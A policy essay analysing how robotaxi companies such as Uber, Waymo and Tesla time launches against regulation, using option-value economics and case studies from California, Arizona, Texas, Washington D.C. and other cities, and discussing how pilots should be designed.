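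Suppose a council thinks a driverless taxi service has a 30% chance of causing the city a loss of 100 and a 70% chance of bringing it a gain of 40. Launching this year instead of next year adds 5 either way. If nobody can undo the launch, its expected value is 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 100 + 5 = 3. If the council can undo it as soon as bad news arrives and avoid the whole loss, the expected value is 0.7 × 40 + 5 = 33.

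The value of waiting a year depends on whether other cities launch. If they do and the council can learn from them, it will approve a launch only if the news is good, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 40, or 28. If no other city launches, the council will know no more next year than it does now. The early bonus will also be gone, so a launch would have an expected value of −2. The council would refuse it, and waiting is therefore worth 0.

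The council should wait if the launch is irreversible and other cities will supply the information, since waiting is then worth 28 and launching is worth 3. It should launch if the service is easy to undo. Most real launches fall between the two. If undoing the service costs R, launching is worth 33 − 0.3R, which is more than the value of waiting for news from other cities only if R is below about 17. So it matters whether a company can raise the cost of reversal after it has permission.

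Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land, which they call "independent learning". For robotaxis, this assumption holds for one city only if another city goes first. If every council waits for the others, all of them get 0. Ottaviani and Wickelgren assume instead that only a launch reveals the effects. They find that a regulator should then block an activity in advance only if its expected effect is negative and undoing it would cost more than some threshold. In the taxi example without the early bonus, that threshold is about 93.

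The company may value an early launch differently from the council. If it collects all the gains but would bear only a tenth of the loss, an irreversible launch is worth 28 − 3 + 5 = 30 to it, compared with 28 for waiting. It would then launch early even if it agreed with the council about every probability.

### When to permit, test or withdraw

Acemoglu and Lensman apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will ever come, but each year without one makes it less likely. A sector should switch when the extra output from switching now exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with the technology after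 a disaster.

An illustration of the model assumes a 20% chance that a disaster is coming at all, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back. The chance that a sector that has adopted the technology suffers a disaster and gets stuck in the first year is about 0.5%. Even this small chance matters because the damage in a stuck sector is one to five times what the sector produces, and it grows with the technology.

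The probability that a disaster is coming falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40 years. Adoption should ideally start slowly and then speed up. If the new technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, about 3% of sectors should have adopted it after 20 years, and full adoption should take about 40 years.

If the new technology raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. In the model, a more capable technology should be adopted more slowly because it also does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes the far future count for more, so a short delay matters relatively little. This result depends on the damage being large. Where the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

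In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, with dangerous uses coming before safer ones. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. Banning the most dangerous uses until a set date, while leaving companies free to choose elsewhere, can correct the order, whereas a single tax on all sectors can only slow adoption.

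The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations and shouldn't guide policy directly. The 20% comes from doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser harms. The model also assumes, as Arrow and Fisher did, that learning comes with time, even if few people use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might itself teach people how to use it safely, which would be a reason to try it in a few sectors first.

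Later models deal with some of these limits. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) considers a developer who learns about the risks privately and a regulator who does not know what the developer might learn. The policy with the best worst-case outcome for the regulator is to charge a fixed fee and then leave the developer alone up to a hard limit on development. The limit guards against a developer who becomes slightly more confident each month that nothing goes wrong, and so continues past the point where a regulator with the same beliefs would stop.

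*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that people learn about both by using it more widely and by waiting, and whose expansion nobody can reverse. The best policy against the worst case is a cap on scale that the regulator raises as evidence comes in. A developer who hears bad news privately can stay below the cap, and one who is too eager cannot go above it. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among the policies that do equally well in the worst case, this is the only one a regulator would still want to keep at every later stage, however far the technology had spread. This matters when a regulator faces a fait accompli, because a regulator who promised to be strict may no longer want to keep that promise. They leave open who should set the cap and how to enforce it.

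Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, study who should look for harms when the regulator can do nothing until the product is on sale. Before then, the company can spend part of its budget on investigating harms, but this lowers its chance of finishing the product. They show that fines, bans and a limited budget for investigations can lead the regulator to make efficient decisions, but that the company then has no reason to investigate. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows a product whose effects are unknown, so evidence of harm would only get the company fined. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans the product unless somebody measures the harm, but then sets fines so high that the company makes no profit. To get companies to investigate, the regulator has to accept making some worse decisions, for instance by banning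 products without proof when the expected harm is small. The model is about products that are hard to modify after launch, so it fits a drug better than a chatbot, which its maker can update overnight.

Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, compare approval before launch, withdrawal after it and liability for harm. They recommend liability to discourage excessive experiments when the activity has only small public benefits, but not when the benefits are large, because the threat of lawsuits would deter companies. They also recommend that regulators who require approval grant it fairly easily.

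In the taxi model, a cap would give a slow legislature time to decide. If an agency holds the service at 5,000 riders from the sixth month, opposition in the twelfth month is 110 against a cost of 70, so lawmakers can still close it. The agency would have to limit contracts as well as riders, since a company that raised its reversal cost to 60 would be safe from closure at 5,000 riders.

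## Robotaxis: starting in permissive states

Uber also tried launching self-driving cars before getting permission, and California stopped it in a week. On 14 December 2016 the company began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco, with an employee at the wheel of each. California required a $150 permit to test self-driving cars, which twenty companies already had. Uber argued that it didn't need one because the state's definition covered only cars that could drive without a person monitoring them, and its cars still needed monitoring.

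Anthony Levandowski, who ran the project, wrote that day that complex rules could slow innovation. He praised Arizona, Nevada, Florida and Pittsburgh for avoiding them and hoped that California would take a similar view. This is fairly good evidence that Uber wanted to change official attitudes in California. Uber may also have had a commercial reason to avoid the permit, since permit holders had to report crashes and occasions when a driver took over, and the state published the reports.

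On the first day, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told Uber to stop, and the attorney general's office threatened to go to court. On 21 December the DMV revoked the registrations of all 16 cars. Officials had a list of these cars, whereas they had to catch Uber's ride-hailing drivers one at a time because those drivers used their own cars.

The next day Uber sent the cars to Arizona, which required no permit. The governor, Doug Ducey, said the state welcomed them "with open arms and wide open roads". By February 2017 Uber was carrying passengers in Tempe, a suburb of Phoenix. In March it also got a California permit for two cars, so the permit was not a major obstacle.

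*The Guardian* reported in 2018, based on emails it had obtained, that Uber had been testing in Phoenix since August 2016 without telling the public. The governor's office denied any secrecy. If the report is right, Uber already had staff and a friendly government in Arizona when it moved the cars there, and California's action mainly affected the timing of the move.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

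On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The federal National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to avoid erratic stops. It relied on the operator to step in, but she had been looking at her phone.

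The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor, along with the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing. Arizona had required little of Uber when the company moved there.

Ducey suspended Uber's tests on 26 March, calling the video of the crash "disturbing and alarming", and Uber closed its Arizona operation in May. But Arizona did not adopt anything like California's system. Seventeen days before the crash, Ducey had issued an order that let companies run cars with nobody at the wheel, and he left it in force. Waymo, which had been testing in the Phoenix suburbs since 2016, started charging for rides there in December 2018. The legislature put the rules into statute in 2021.

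### Arizona, Texas and California

Any company that wants to run cars without a driver in Arizona must state in writing that the cars meet federal law, can obey traffic law and can reach a "minimal risk condition" (usually a stop somewhere safe) if the system fails. It must also give the state a plan for how police should deal with the cars. The state does not test the cars or the software first.

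Texas required no permit for robotaxis between 2017 and 2026. Its new system, which legislators created in 2025 through Senate Bill 2807, looks a lot like Arizona's. Fox 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (2026) lists the conditions, which include a recording device, compliance with traffic law and the ability to reach a minimal risk condition. In June 2026 the state also opened a public process for reporting serious safety concerns, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV, 2026). The Dallas Express reported that the department is unlikely to act on complaints that don't involve a risk of death or serious injury. A complaint about a car that blocks a street for twenty minutes probably wouldn't qualify.

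California requires test miles and a safety case before it approves a driverless car, and a second agency has to approve the paid ride.

| | Arizona | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives permission | Department of Transportation | Department of Motor Vehicles, since May 2026 | DMV for the car, utilities commission for the paid ride |
| What a company must show first | A written statement about the cars and a plan for police | A written statement, a plan for emergency services, a recorder and insurance | Test mileage, a safety case, then a passenger permit |
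| What cities may do | No part in the approval | Nothing, as state law bars local rules | Protest to the state agencies |

California can also change a permit quickly after granting it. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a closed stretch of freeway near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways across the state. The restriction covers both the company's commercial permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

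Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's DMV has no authority. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company said it wanted to "evaluate our performance". This makes engineering sense, because a fault in recognising roadworks would probably affect cars in other states too. The California regulator's decision therefore also ended up changing the service in states with much lighter rules.

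### California's two agencies and the vote of August 2023

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) has to approve paid rides because it has long regulated limousines and similar services. A company that uses the cars to deliver parcels deals only with the DMV.

In 2023 Cruise and Waymo asked the CPUC to let them charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. They already had the DMV's approval for their cars. Until then Cruise could charge only at night and in part of the city, and Waymo could charge only with a person at the wheel. San Francisco's transport and fire departments objected, mainly because stalled cars had got in the way of emergency crews. On 10 August, after more than six hours of public comment, the commissioners approved both requests three to one.

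Genevieve Shiroma, who voted against, wanted more information about the trouble with emergency crews. John Reynolds, a former general counsel of Cruise, voted in favour. He said that the data to compare the cars with human drivers did not exist yet, but that he believed in the technology's potential. Much of that data could only come from more driving, so the commission would have had some trouble getting it by waiting.

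Dividing the work between two agencies made it harder for the city to get an answer. San Francisco was complaining about how the cars behaved on its streets, which is mostly the DMV's responsibility, though the hearing was at the CPUC. City officials could file protests and speak, like anyone else, but had no vote. Route Fifty's *AVs are coming, whether local officials like it or not* (2023) predicted more such fights as the cars reached other cities. Eleven weeks after the approval, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, following an accident between one of its cars and a pedestrian.

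### Tesla and the Texas calendar

Elon Musk said in January 2025 that Tesla would start a paid driverless service that June in Austin, where it has its head office and a large factory. The Texas legislature was in session for most of the time between January and June, and it passed Senate Bill 2807 before adjourning on 2 June.

On 18 June seven Democratic legislators wrote to Tesla asking it to wait until the new law took effect on 1 September. Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill on 20 June. Tesla opened its service to invited riders on 22 June, with a small fleet and a flat fare of $4.20. Nobody sat at the wheel, but a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat could stop the car.

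The rest of the calendar weakens the impression that the company was hurrying to launch ahead of a law. From 1 September the law allowed state agencies to start work without requiring them to enforce anything, according to TxDMV. The department had proposed its rules on 10 July and had until 1 December to adopt them, as the governor's Regulatory Compliance Division noted in a review. The last of the rules took effect on 27 February 2026, and companies did not need an authorization until 28 May.

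Tesla ran its service for 340 days before it needed the state's permission. If it had waited, as the legislators asked, it would have started 71 days later and still had almost nine months without a permit requirement, so waiting would have put it under hardly any more supervision.

The launch cannot have affected the vote on the bill, which came first. Musk's announcement in January might have, but Waymo was already carrying passengers in Austin through Uber's app by March 2025, so legislators had reason to think about driverless cars even without the announcement. Officials may have written more lenient rules because two services were already operating, but it would take emails or testimony to show that.

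Texas records listed Tesla as an authorized operator on 28 May 2026, the first day it needed to be listed, according to the trade site EVMagz. Its fleet then had 42 vehicles, far fewer than Waymo had in Texas, TeslaMagz reported. Tesla had begun giving some rides with no employee in the car that January, and by August the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running that way, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026).

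Tesla's registered fleet then grew quickly. By late November the company had registered 1,107 Cybercabs, its two-seat robotaxis, in Texas, including 285 on a single day. Riders had logged only 518 of them on the road, according to *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026). The number in service is probably between the two, because some registered cars may not be in use and riders won't have logged every working car.

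### What a city can do

On 14 September 2026 San Diego's city council voted unanimously to urge the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). Two council members held a news conference beforehand with transport workers and union leaders. KOGO News' *SD Rollout Of Autonomous Cars To Slow Down?* (2026) reported that the resolution also called for protecting workers whose jobs the cars might threaten.

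A resolution is a formal statement of the council's opinion that no company has to obey. The council could not pass an ordinance instead, because California's vehicle code lets cities make traffic rules only where the state has authorised them to. If it had limited Waymo to 100 cars, Waymo could have challenged the limit in court and would very likely have won.

San Diego's regional transit board also acted early, voting 12–1 against expansion without local oversight in January 2026, when Waymo was still doing preliminary testing there. It asked the state to restore "the right of communities to vote" on the cars and planned formal protests to both state agencies, according to Times of San Diego (2026). But San Diego lacked the power to stop Waymo that many cities had, and were too slow to use, when Uber arrived in the 2010s. In November, after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley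 station, local transport officials again asked for more control, according to *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026).

Other Californian cities have done much the same. In 2024, San Francisco passed a resolution supporting a state bill that would have let local governments regulate the cars. The Teamsters (2024), a union that represents many drivers, applauded the resolution, but the bill did not become law. *Laws and Regulations Governing the Use of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a report from LADOT, the Los Angeles transport department, recommended supporting similar bills. A resolution from the City of Los Angeles (2026) then backed a narrower bill that would set penalties of up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs emergency work and give the money to the local government.

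Cities have more power to regulate robotaxis where the state has not reserved that power for itself. City leaders in Boston and Seattle have proposed ordinances that would ban driverless cars, according to Axios' *Why Waymo could face roadblocks* (2026). Driverless cars are legal in about half the country. Some other states have no law on them, so a company that wants to launch there has to guess how officials will interpret existing rules.

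### Bills in Congress

Congress could also take power over automated vehicles away from the states. In September 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have barred states and cities from setting their own rules on the design, construction or performance of highly automated vehicles. States would have kept control of licensing, insurance and traffic law. A companion bill stalled in the Senate in 2018. House Republicans revived the idea in early 2026 with a new SELF DRIVE Act, but states could still regulate the vehicles that November, when California used its powers to take Waymo off the freeways.

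A national rule could pass as part of a large transport bill, because Congress has to renew its highway programmes every few years and members often try to add smaller measures. The current bill, introduced in May 2026, would authorise $580 billion over five years, according to NACo (2026), which represents county governments. The chairman of the House transport committee said in July that the full House would not take it up until after the August recess (Ogozalek, 2026). The existing programmes were due to expire on 30 September.

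Representative Kevin Mullin, a Democrat from south of San Francisco, introduced another bill in July 2026 that would set national standards for keeping automated vehicles out of the way of emergency services, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). San Diego's resolution supports the bill, as does San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, who had come into office presenting Waymo's growth as good for the city, DiFeliciantonio reported. Lurie cannot order Waymo to change how its cars behave, so asking Congress is reasonable, though slow.

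### Where the cars run now

Waymo runs driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. In the same week, Aguilar Prieto (2026) gave 13 operating areas in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, possibly because the boundaries were drawn differently. The other American companies are far behind. In March 2026, Muller (2026) described Tesla and Amazon-owned Zoox as still mostly testing, though Tesla has expanded since.

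| Company | Places | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando, Atlanta and others | Paid and driverless, with no freeway rides since November 2026 |
| Tesla | Austin, with authorization for all of Texas | Paid, and apparently driverless throughout since August 2026 |
| Tesla | Las Vegas | Permission for 10 cars, granted in August 2026 |
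| Zoox | Las Vegas and San Francisco | Free driverless rides from late 2025 |

Outside the United States, Baidu was running paid driverless cars in Wuhan and other Chinese cities by the end of 2025, and WeRide had started in Abu Dhabi.

Companies use driving records from their first cities to argue for expanding to others. In disputes, Waymo has cited a 95% reduction in serious crashes and an 82% reduction in crashes that cause injuries, compared with human drivers. Those comparisons require many miles of driving. American drivers kill a little over one person per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to kill two or three people over 200 million miles, but only about 0.01 over one million.

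TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* reported that Tesla had driven one million unsupervised miles, about 200 million fewer than Waymo. If neither company's cars had killed anyone, Waymo's mileage would be useful evidence about the risk of deaths, while Tesla's would be almost none. A company that starts early in a permissive state therefore gathers safety evidence that a later rival lacks. That evidence is weaker when the next city has different conditions, since a good record on dry suburban roads in Arizona is little guide to how the cars would perform in Boston in February.

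### Law, weather and demand

Uber's cars clearly left San Francisco when they did because of the law. It is much less clear that driverless car companies in general choose places for their laws, because Arizona, Texas, Florida and Georgia have mild winters, wide roads and fast-growing suburbs as well as permissive rules. Choosing cities by weather alone would have produced a similar list.

The useful cases are places where either the law or the weather favors robotaxis, but not both. California has strict rules and good weather, and Waymo opened in San Francisco and Los Angeles before Dallas or Houston. Waymo is based in California, and the two cities have many people who pay for rides, which evidently made the permits worth the trouble. Michigan has allowed driverless cars since 2016, but it has snow. Waymo was testing there in the winter of 2017 but did not announce a service in Detroit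 until November 2025. The first ten areas where Waymo opened to the public all have mild winters.

Google also seems to have chosen its early test sites more for engineering reasons than political ones. Before it turned its self-driving project into Waymo, it sent test cars to Kirkland, near Seattle, for the rain, and to Phoenix for the heat and dust. Neither Washington State nor Arizona required a permit, which may have helped, but Google's search for bad weather suggests that the law wasn't its only consideration.

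New York and Washington, D.C. are dense cities with many taxi riders, but both still require a human operator, so companies cannot sell driverless rides there. The law seems to determine where a company can open at all. Among the places that allow driverless rides, weather and the number of likely customers seem to matter more than the law, and a rich company will go through a long permit process to enter a large enough city.

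The law can also determine how a service operates when it launches. Tesla put employees in the passenger seat when it opened in Austin. When it began service in the San Francisco area a month later, it put them in the driver's seat because it had no California permit to carry passengers without a driver. Las Vegas is warm and dry, and full of visitors who need rides. In 2026 Tesla asked Nevada for up to 5,000 robotaxis there, and the regulator granted 10, capped their speed at 45 miles an hour and barred them from picking up passengers at the airport, according to Popa (2026), in *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*.

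## Tests and pilots before full approval

A company that is not yet allowed to run a driverless service in a city can still test its cars on the streets there, usually with a person at the wheel. Waymo did this in Washington, D.C., New York, Chicago and Minneapolis. In Washington it also campaigned openly to change the law, and that campaign is unusually well documented.

### What a company can do without full approval

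Mapping usually comes first. Employees drive the company's cars by hand while sensors record kerbs, lane markings, signs and traffic lights, and engineers turn the recordings into a detailed map. Because a licensed person is driving, the law mostly treats the car like any other. Next, the software drives while a trained employee sits at the wheel. Some places allow this freely, and others require a permit or advance notice. The company then takes the employee out of the car, a step that neither Washington nor New York has allowed.

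These steps have sound engineering reasons. Stephanie Dock, who manages the autonomous vehicle programme at the District Department of Transportation (DDOT), told a panel in 2025 that Washington has many unannounced motorcades, in which two or three black cars run red lights (quoted in Masley, *What's blocking Waymo in DC and how can we fix it?*). Software trained to drive in Phoenix won't have encountered many of these. Chicago and Minneapolis also have much snowier winters than the cities where Waymo started.

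During the tests, a company can also try to win support from the public and officials. It can announce a launch year, advertise, collect the names of interested people and ask them to write to lawmakers. It can lease a depot, hire lobbyists, and ask the legislature for a limited pilot if full approval looks unlikely. But it cannot sell driverless rides until the law changes.

### Washington, D.C.

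Washington's rules for self-driving vehicles were already incomplete when Waymo arrived. A 2020 act required DDOT to set up a permit programme for testing and to submit a report by 1 October 2022 recommending how the city could safely accommodate the vehicles. DDOT published draft permit rules in January 2022 but never finished them, and it did not publish the report either, according to Masley, who campaigns for legalisation.

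Waymo and other companies began testing in early 2024, before there was a permit system. The council's first response, that March, was an emergency law restricting the tests. Until DDOT's permit programme existed, the law banned testing without a person in the car and required companies to notify the department in advance. The council renewed the measure several times and made it permanent in March 2025.

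In the same month, Waymo (2025) announced that it would "be ready for riders" in Washington in 2026. It promised only that it would be ready, and said it would work with policymakers on the rules it needed. DDOT staff noticed the mismatch. In slides shown to a Maryland Department of Transportation (2025) working group, they set Waymo's launch year beside DDOT's own plan to write recommendations. Dock told the 2025 panel that she was "eagerly awaiting" how the companies would manage it, and that they had political levers that she, as a staff member, did not.

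Announcing a service a year before the law allows it has an ordinary commercial purpose, because it tells investors, future staff and rival companies where the company is going. In this case, the announcement also made the city look late. By February 2026, *Axios* was writing of a robotaxi rollout that had "slowed to a crawl", though no law had ever scheduled one. The city was more than three years late with its own report, so journalists would have had reason to criticize it anyway. City officials blamed a spending freeze, but The 51st's *What's the deal with self-driving cars in D.C.?* points out that this does not explain why they failed to finish the report in 2023 or 2024.

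Dock also suggested that Washington might matter to the industry more than its size implies, because a company that wants Congress to go easy on self-driving cars had better not disrupt its members' journeys. As an official's inference, this is weak evidence of companies' motives, but it does describe a real risk of choosing Washington, where a stalled car may delay the people who write the national rules.

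Waymo openly sought political support from DC residents. In a message published in *Bring Waymo to DC in 2026*, on the local news blog PoPville, the company asked for help because the city might not change its rules in time. It wrote that hearing from "current and future" riders would encourage policymakers, and it invited people to sign up for updates, chances to advocate and offers from Waymo. According to Masley, 1,500 residents contacted city hall.

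Waymo also lobbied in the ordinary way. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found disclosure filings that showed monthly retainers of $10,000 each for a firm founded by a former council member and for a lobbyist at the law firm Holland & Knight. Eight current or former Waymo officials were also listed as lobbyists. In June the company published an article under its own name, Waymo's *Navigating the Future* (2026), in a local newspaper, the *Washington Informer*, the day before the Democratic primary for mayor. One leading candidate favoured driverless cars and the other was sceptical. The date may well be a coincidence, as the company had been campaigning for months.

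Charles Allen, who chairs the council's transport committee, had refused to move any bill until DDOT finished its report. He also blamed the mayor, Muriel Bowser, for issuing no permits for driverless tests, according to Axios' *Why D.C. hasn't greenlit Waymo and other robotaxis* (2025). DDOT released the report in April 2026. DDOT had written most of it in 2024, according to the law firm Sidley's *D.C. Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles*. On 1 May Allen and two colleagues introduced the *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026*.

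The bill would have legalised driverless taxis, but a company would have had to drive 250,000 test miles inside the District, pay $6 million in fees for a three-year permit and start with no more than 200 cars. It could not have opened to passengers before 1 January 2028. With 200 cars, the permit would have cost $10,000 per car per year. A tax of 15 cents a mile would have added about $8,200 a year for a car that drives 150 miles a day. Sidley points out that a ride-hailing company with human drivers pays $5,500 in application fees for its whole service.

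Allen's committee heard about ten hours of testimony on 13 July. Companies and business groups mostly supported the bill but wanted looser terms, while unions and ride-hailing drivers opposed it, largely over the jobs of some 35,000 gig workers. This account comes from *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns* (Fischer and Reinstein, 2026). Fischer and Reinstein work for Holland & Knight, the firm whose lobbyist Waymo had hired. Waymo accepted the idea of paying to retrain drivers. It objected mainly to the cap, according to Axios' *Waymo expects D.C. robotaxi talks to continue this summer* (2026).

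In August Waymo told reporters that it had leased a third site in the city, for charging and repairs. It cited "tens of millions of dollars" and "hundreds of jobs" without exact figures, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Jacks Up Lobbying In Washington, DC* (2026), which relays an Axios report. The depot was already useful, since test cars need charging and new tyres. It also addressed Dock's concern that without depots in the District, maintenance jobs would go to Maryland and Virginia and the cars would drive more empty miles. But an idle depot would mostly hurt the company. The council can take a running service away from its riders, but people who might one day work at the depot have no jobs there yet to lose.

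By the autumn the argument was largely about timing. Janeese Lewis George, a council member and the presumptive next mayor, wrote on 15 October that the city faced a jobs crisis and that rushing legalisation would be irresponsible when AI was expected to displace workers. *JLG* (Prince Of Petworth, 2026) reported that she asked colleagues not to pass the bill that year. Allen had also wanted to move slowly and had said he didn't mind if other cities went first. By May he thought Washington need not be first but should not be last.

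The bill's start date weakens the complaint about haste. Even if the council had passed it on the day of the committee vote, the first passengers would have had to wait 415 days. But Lewis George would have had to run a programme whose fees, caps and worker payments the old council had fixed, so she had a reason to want the decision left until after January. The other side had a reason to act sooner. Masley had argued in the spring that a new mayor would find it much harder to undo a law already passed than to prevent one. Unions also stood to gain from delay. An *Axios* columnist guessed in July that they were holding out for a better deal, and that they would be in a stronger bargaining position if Lewis George won.

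Critics of the council thought that delay amounted to a ban. City Journal complained that officials' safety fears were not tied to any standard that Waymo could meet. That is a reasonable criticism of Lewis George's remark, earlier in the year, that the city was not ready "at this moment", but it is much less fair to Allen's bill, which set out mileage, insurance and reporting requirements. No safety standard could have answered the objection about jobs, because cars that drive better would replace more drivers.

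The motion failed on 12 November because the committee's vote was tied. Unpassed bills lapse at the end of the council's two-year session, so supporters will probably have to start again in 2027 with a mayor who has asked them to slow down.

### New York, Chicago and Minneapolis

New York State requires a human operator behind the wheel. Waymo held a New York City permit to test eight cars with a trained specialist in each, and it could not charge passengers. In early 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed to allow limited driverless service outside the city and to let the city's mayor and council decide whether to allow it there. She withdrew the plan in February, and her spokesperson explained that the support "was not there" in the legislature. Masley thinks, plausibly, that unions had made the plan too politically risky in an election year. Waymo's permit expired on 31 March.

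The eight test cars were in Manhattan, but the governor's plan would have brought the service first to places such as Buffalo. A legislator from Buffalo could therefore learn little from the tests. The cars also had a person in the driver's seat, so even people who saw them did not see them running without one.

The cars had an even smaller presence in Chicago. People have driven them manually since February 2026 to map the streets, while a bill to allow a driverless pilot stalled in the Illinois legislature. Missing the spring session can lengthen the delay because, under the state constitution, a bill that passes after 31 May cannot take effect before the following June unless three-fifths of the members of each house vote for an earlier date.

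Minneapolis is different because opponents were the ones trying to change the rules. According to Masley, branches of the Service Employees International Union started organising against driverless cars in Minnesota before Waymo announced that it was coming. They wanted a law requiring a human driver in every vehicle. The Minneapolis council passed a similar ordinance requiring a human monitor in each car, but the mayor vetoed it. The council voted 7–5 to override the veto, which failed because it needed nine of the thirteen members. In 2024, the council had found enough votes to override a veto on ride-hailing drivers' pay.

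| City | What the law forbade | What Waymo did first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, D.C. | Any driverless service, and driverless testing | Supervised tests from 2024, an announced launch in 2026, a letter campaign, lobbying and depots | Legalisation bill failed on a tied committee vote, 12 November 2026 |
| New York | Cars with nobody at the wheel | Supervised tests with up to eight cars | Governor withdrew her plan in February 2026, and the permit expired on 31 March |
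| Chicago | Driverless service, unless the state approved a pilot | Mapping by human drivers from February 2026 | Pilot bill stalled |
| Minneapolis | The council tried to forbid cars without a human monitor | Early testing | Mayor vetoed the ordinance, and the override failed 7–5 |

### Why early presence did so little

In these cases, the side that had to change the law lost or stalled every time, whether that side was Waymo or its opponents. They don't support the idea that a company wins by arriving early. Waymo needed officials in Washington, New York and Illinois to pass something new, and they did not. In Minneapolis, a clear majority of those voting was against the company, but its opponents failed to pass a new measure because they needed two-thirds of the vote.

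Uber usually started from a better position than driverless-car companies, because taxi law was unclear enough for it to carry passengers while officials decided what to do. A driverless-car company has far less room to do this where a rule plainly requires a person at the wheel. During each month of delay, it pays for engineers, lobbyists and rent without collecting fares.

Waymo also lacked riders in these cities, which may have mattered more than the number of letters it received in support. The 1,500 residents who contacted Washington officials for Waymo were roughly 0.2% of the population. The emails that defended Uber in New York in 2015 amounted to about the same share of that much larger city, but Uber's users were defending a service they already had.

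Testing openly also gives opponents time to prepare. Ride-hailing companies often opened before taxi owners and unions had organised, but supervised cars with a company's name on the side make its plans public a year or more ahead. In Washington, unions had more than two years between the first tests and the committee vote, during which they helped choose a mayoral candidate. An official of one union that endorsed Lewis George cited her opposition to Waymo as a reason. In Boston, where the council was considering a bill to require human operators, the Teamsters organised a coalition called Labor United Against Waymo.

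Masley proposes that every city with Waymo met at least one of three conditions: a state law overrode local objections, a mayor or governor championed the technology, or a regulator followed a timetable. He thinks Washington met none. The conditions fit the cities where Waymo runs, but he chose them after seeing where it had succeeded, and "championed" could describe many governors. Still, all three are about the government rather than how long Waymo had been testing.

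Early testing may also give a company an advantage over later entrants. If Washington does legalise driverless taxis on terms like Allen's, the company that has already driven 250,000 miles there can apply at once. A rival starting with 25 cars, each covering 100 miles a day, would need 100 days to drive that far, as well as maps, depots and staff. Sidley thinks only the richest companies could afford the permit fees. So a company can lose the political argument for years and still have a sufficient commercial reason to stay.

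### When a pilot is a real test

Legislators who are unsure often choose a pilot because it seems to commit them to very little, but whether it does depends on the design. A pilot is a real test if officials have said in advance which results would lead them to approve the product and which would lead them to stop it. Otherwise, it may only give the company a small permitted presence that it can expand and that officials will find awkward to remove.

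Choosing the size of a pilot is difficult, because one that is too small provides little evidence. Suppose human drivers in a city have one crash that causes an injury for every million miles. Eight test cars that each drive 100 miles a day cover 292,000 miles in a year, in which human drivers would have about 0.3 such crashes. A year without an injury would then be the most likely result even if the cars were no safer than people. Engineers can still learn how the software handles double-parked lorries, but eight cars don't drive enough miles to measure the injury rate.

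Two hundred cars that each drive 150 miles a day cover about 11 million miles in a year, and human drivers would have 11 injury crashes over that distance. If the driverless cars had only three, that would be strong evidence that they were safer, since cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have three or fewer less than 1% of the time. So a fleet under the cap in Washington's bill could have tested the injury rate within a year, but not the death rate, because human drivers would be expected to kill only about 0.13 people over the same distance.

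But a 200-car pilot also creates a constituency for keeping the service. If each car gives 20 rides a day and a regular customer takes two rides a week, the pilot has 14,000 regular customers. Officials who want enough evidence to judge the service must therefore let it become fairly popular first. They can reduce this problem by raising the cap in steps that depend on results and by telling riders the end date from the start.

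The Washington bill would have let companies expand in steps, but a good safety record alone would not have earned a company more cars. To go beyond 200 cars, a company would have had to submit a plan for parking, fair waiting times across the city's wards and fewer empty trips. DDOT could then have raised the limit, but only by making a new rule. It had already failed for four years to finish its rules on testing, so Waymo had some reason to fear that the cap would last a long time.

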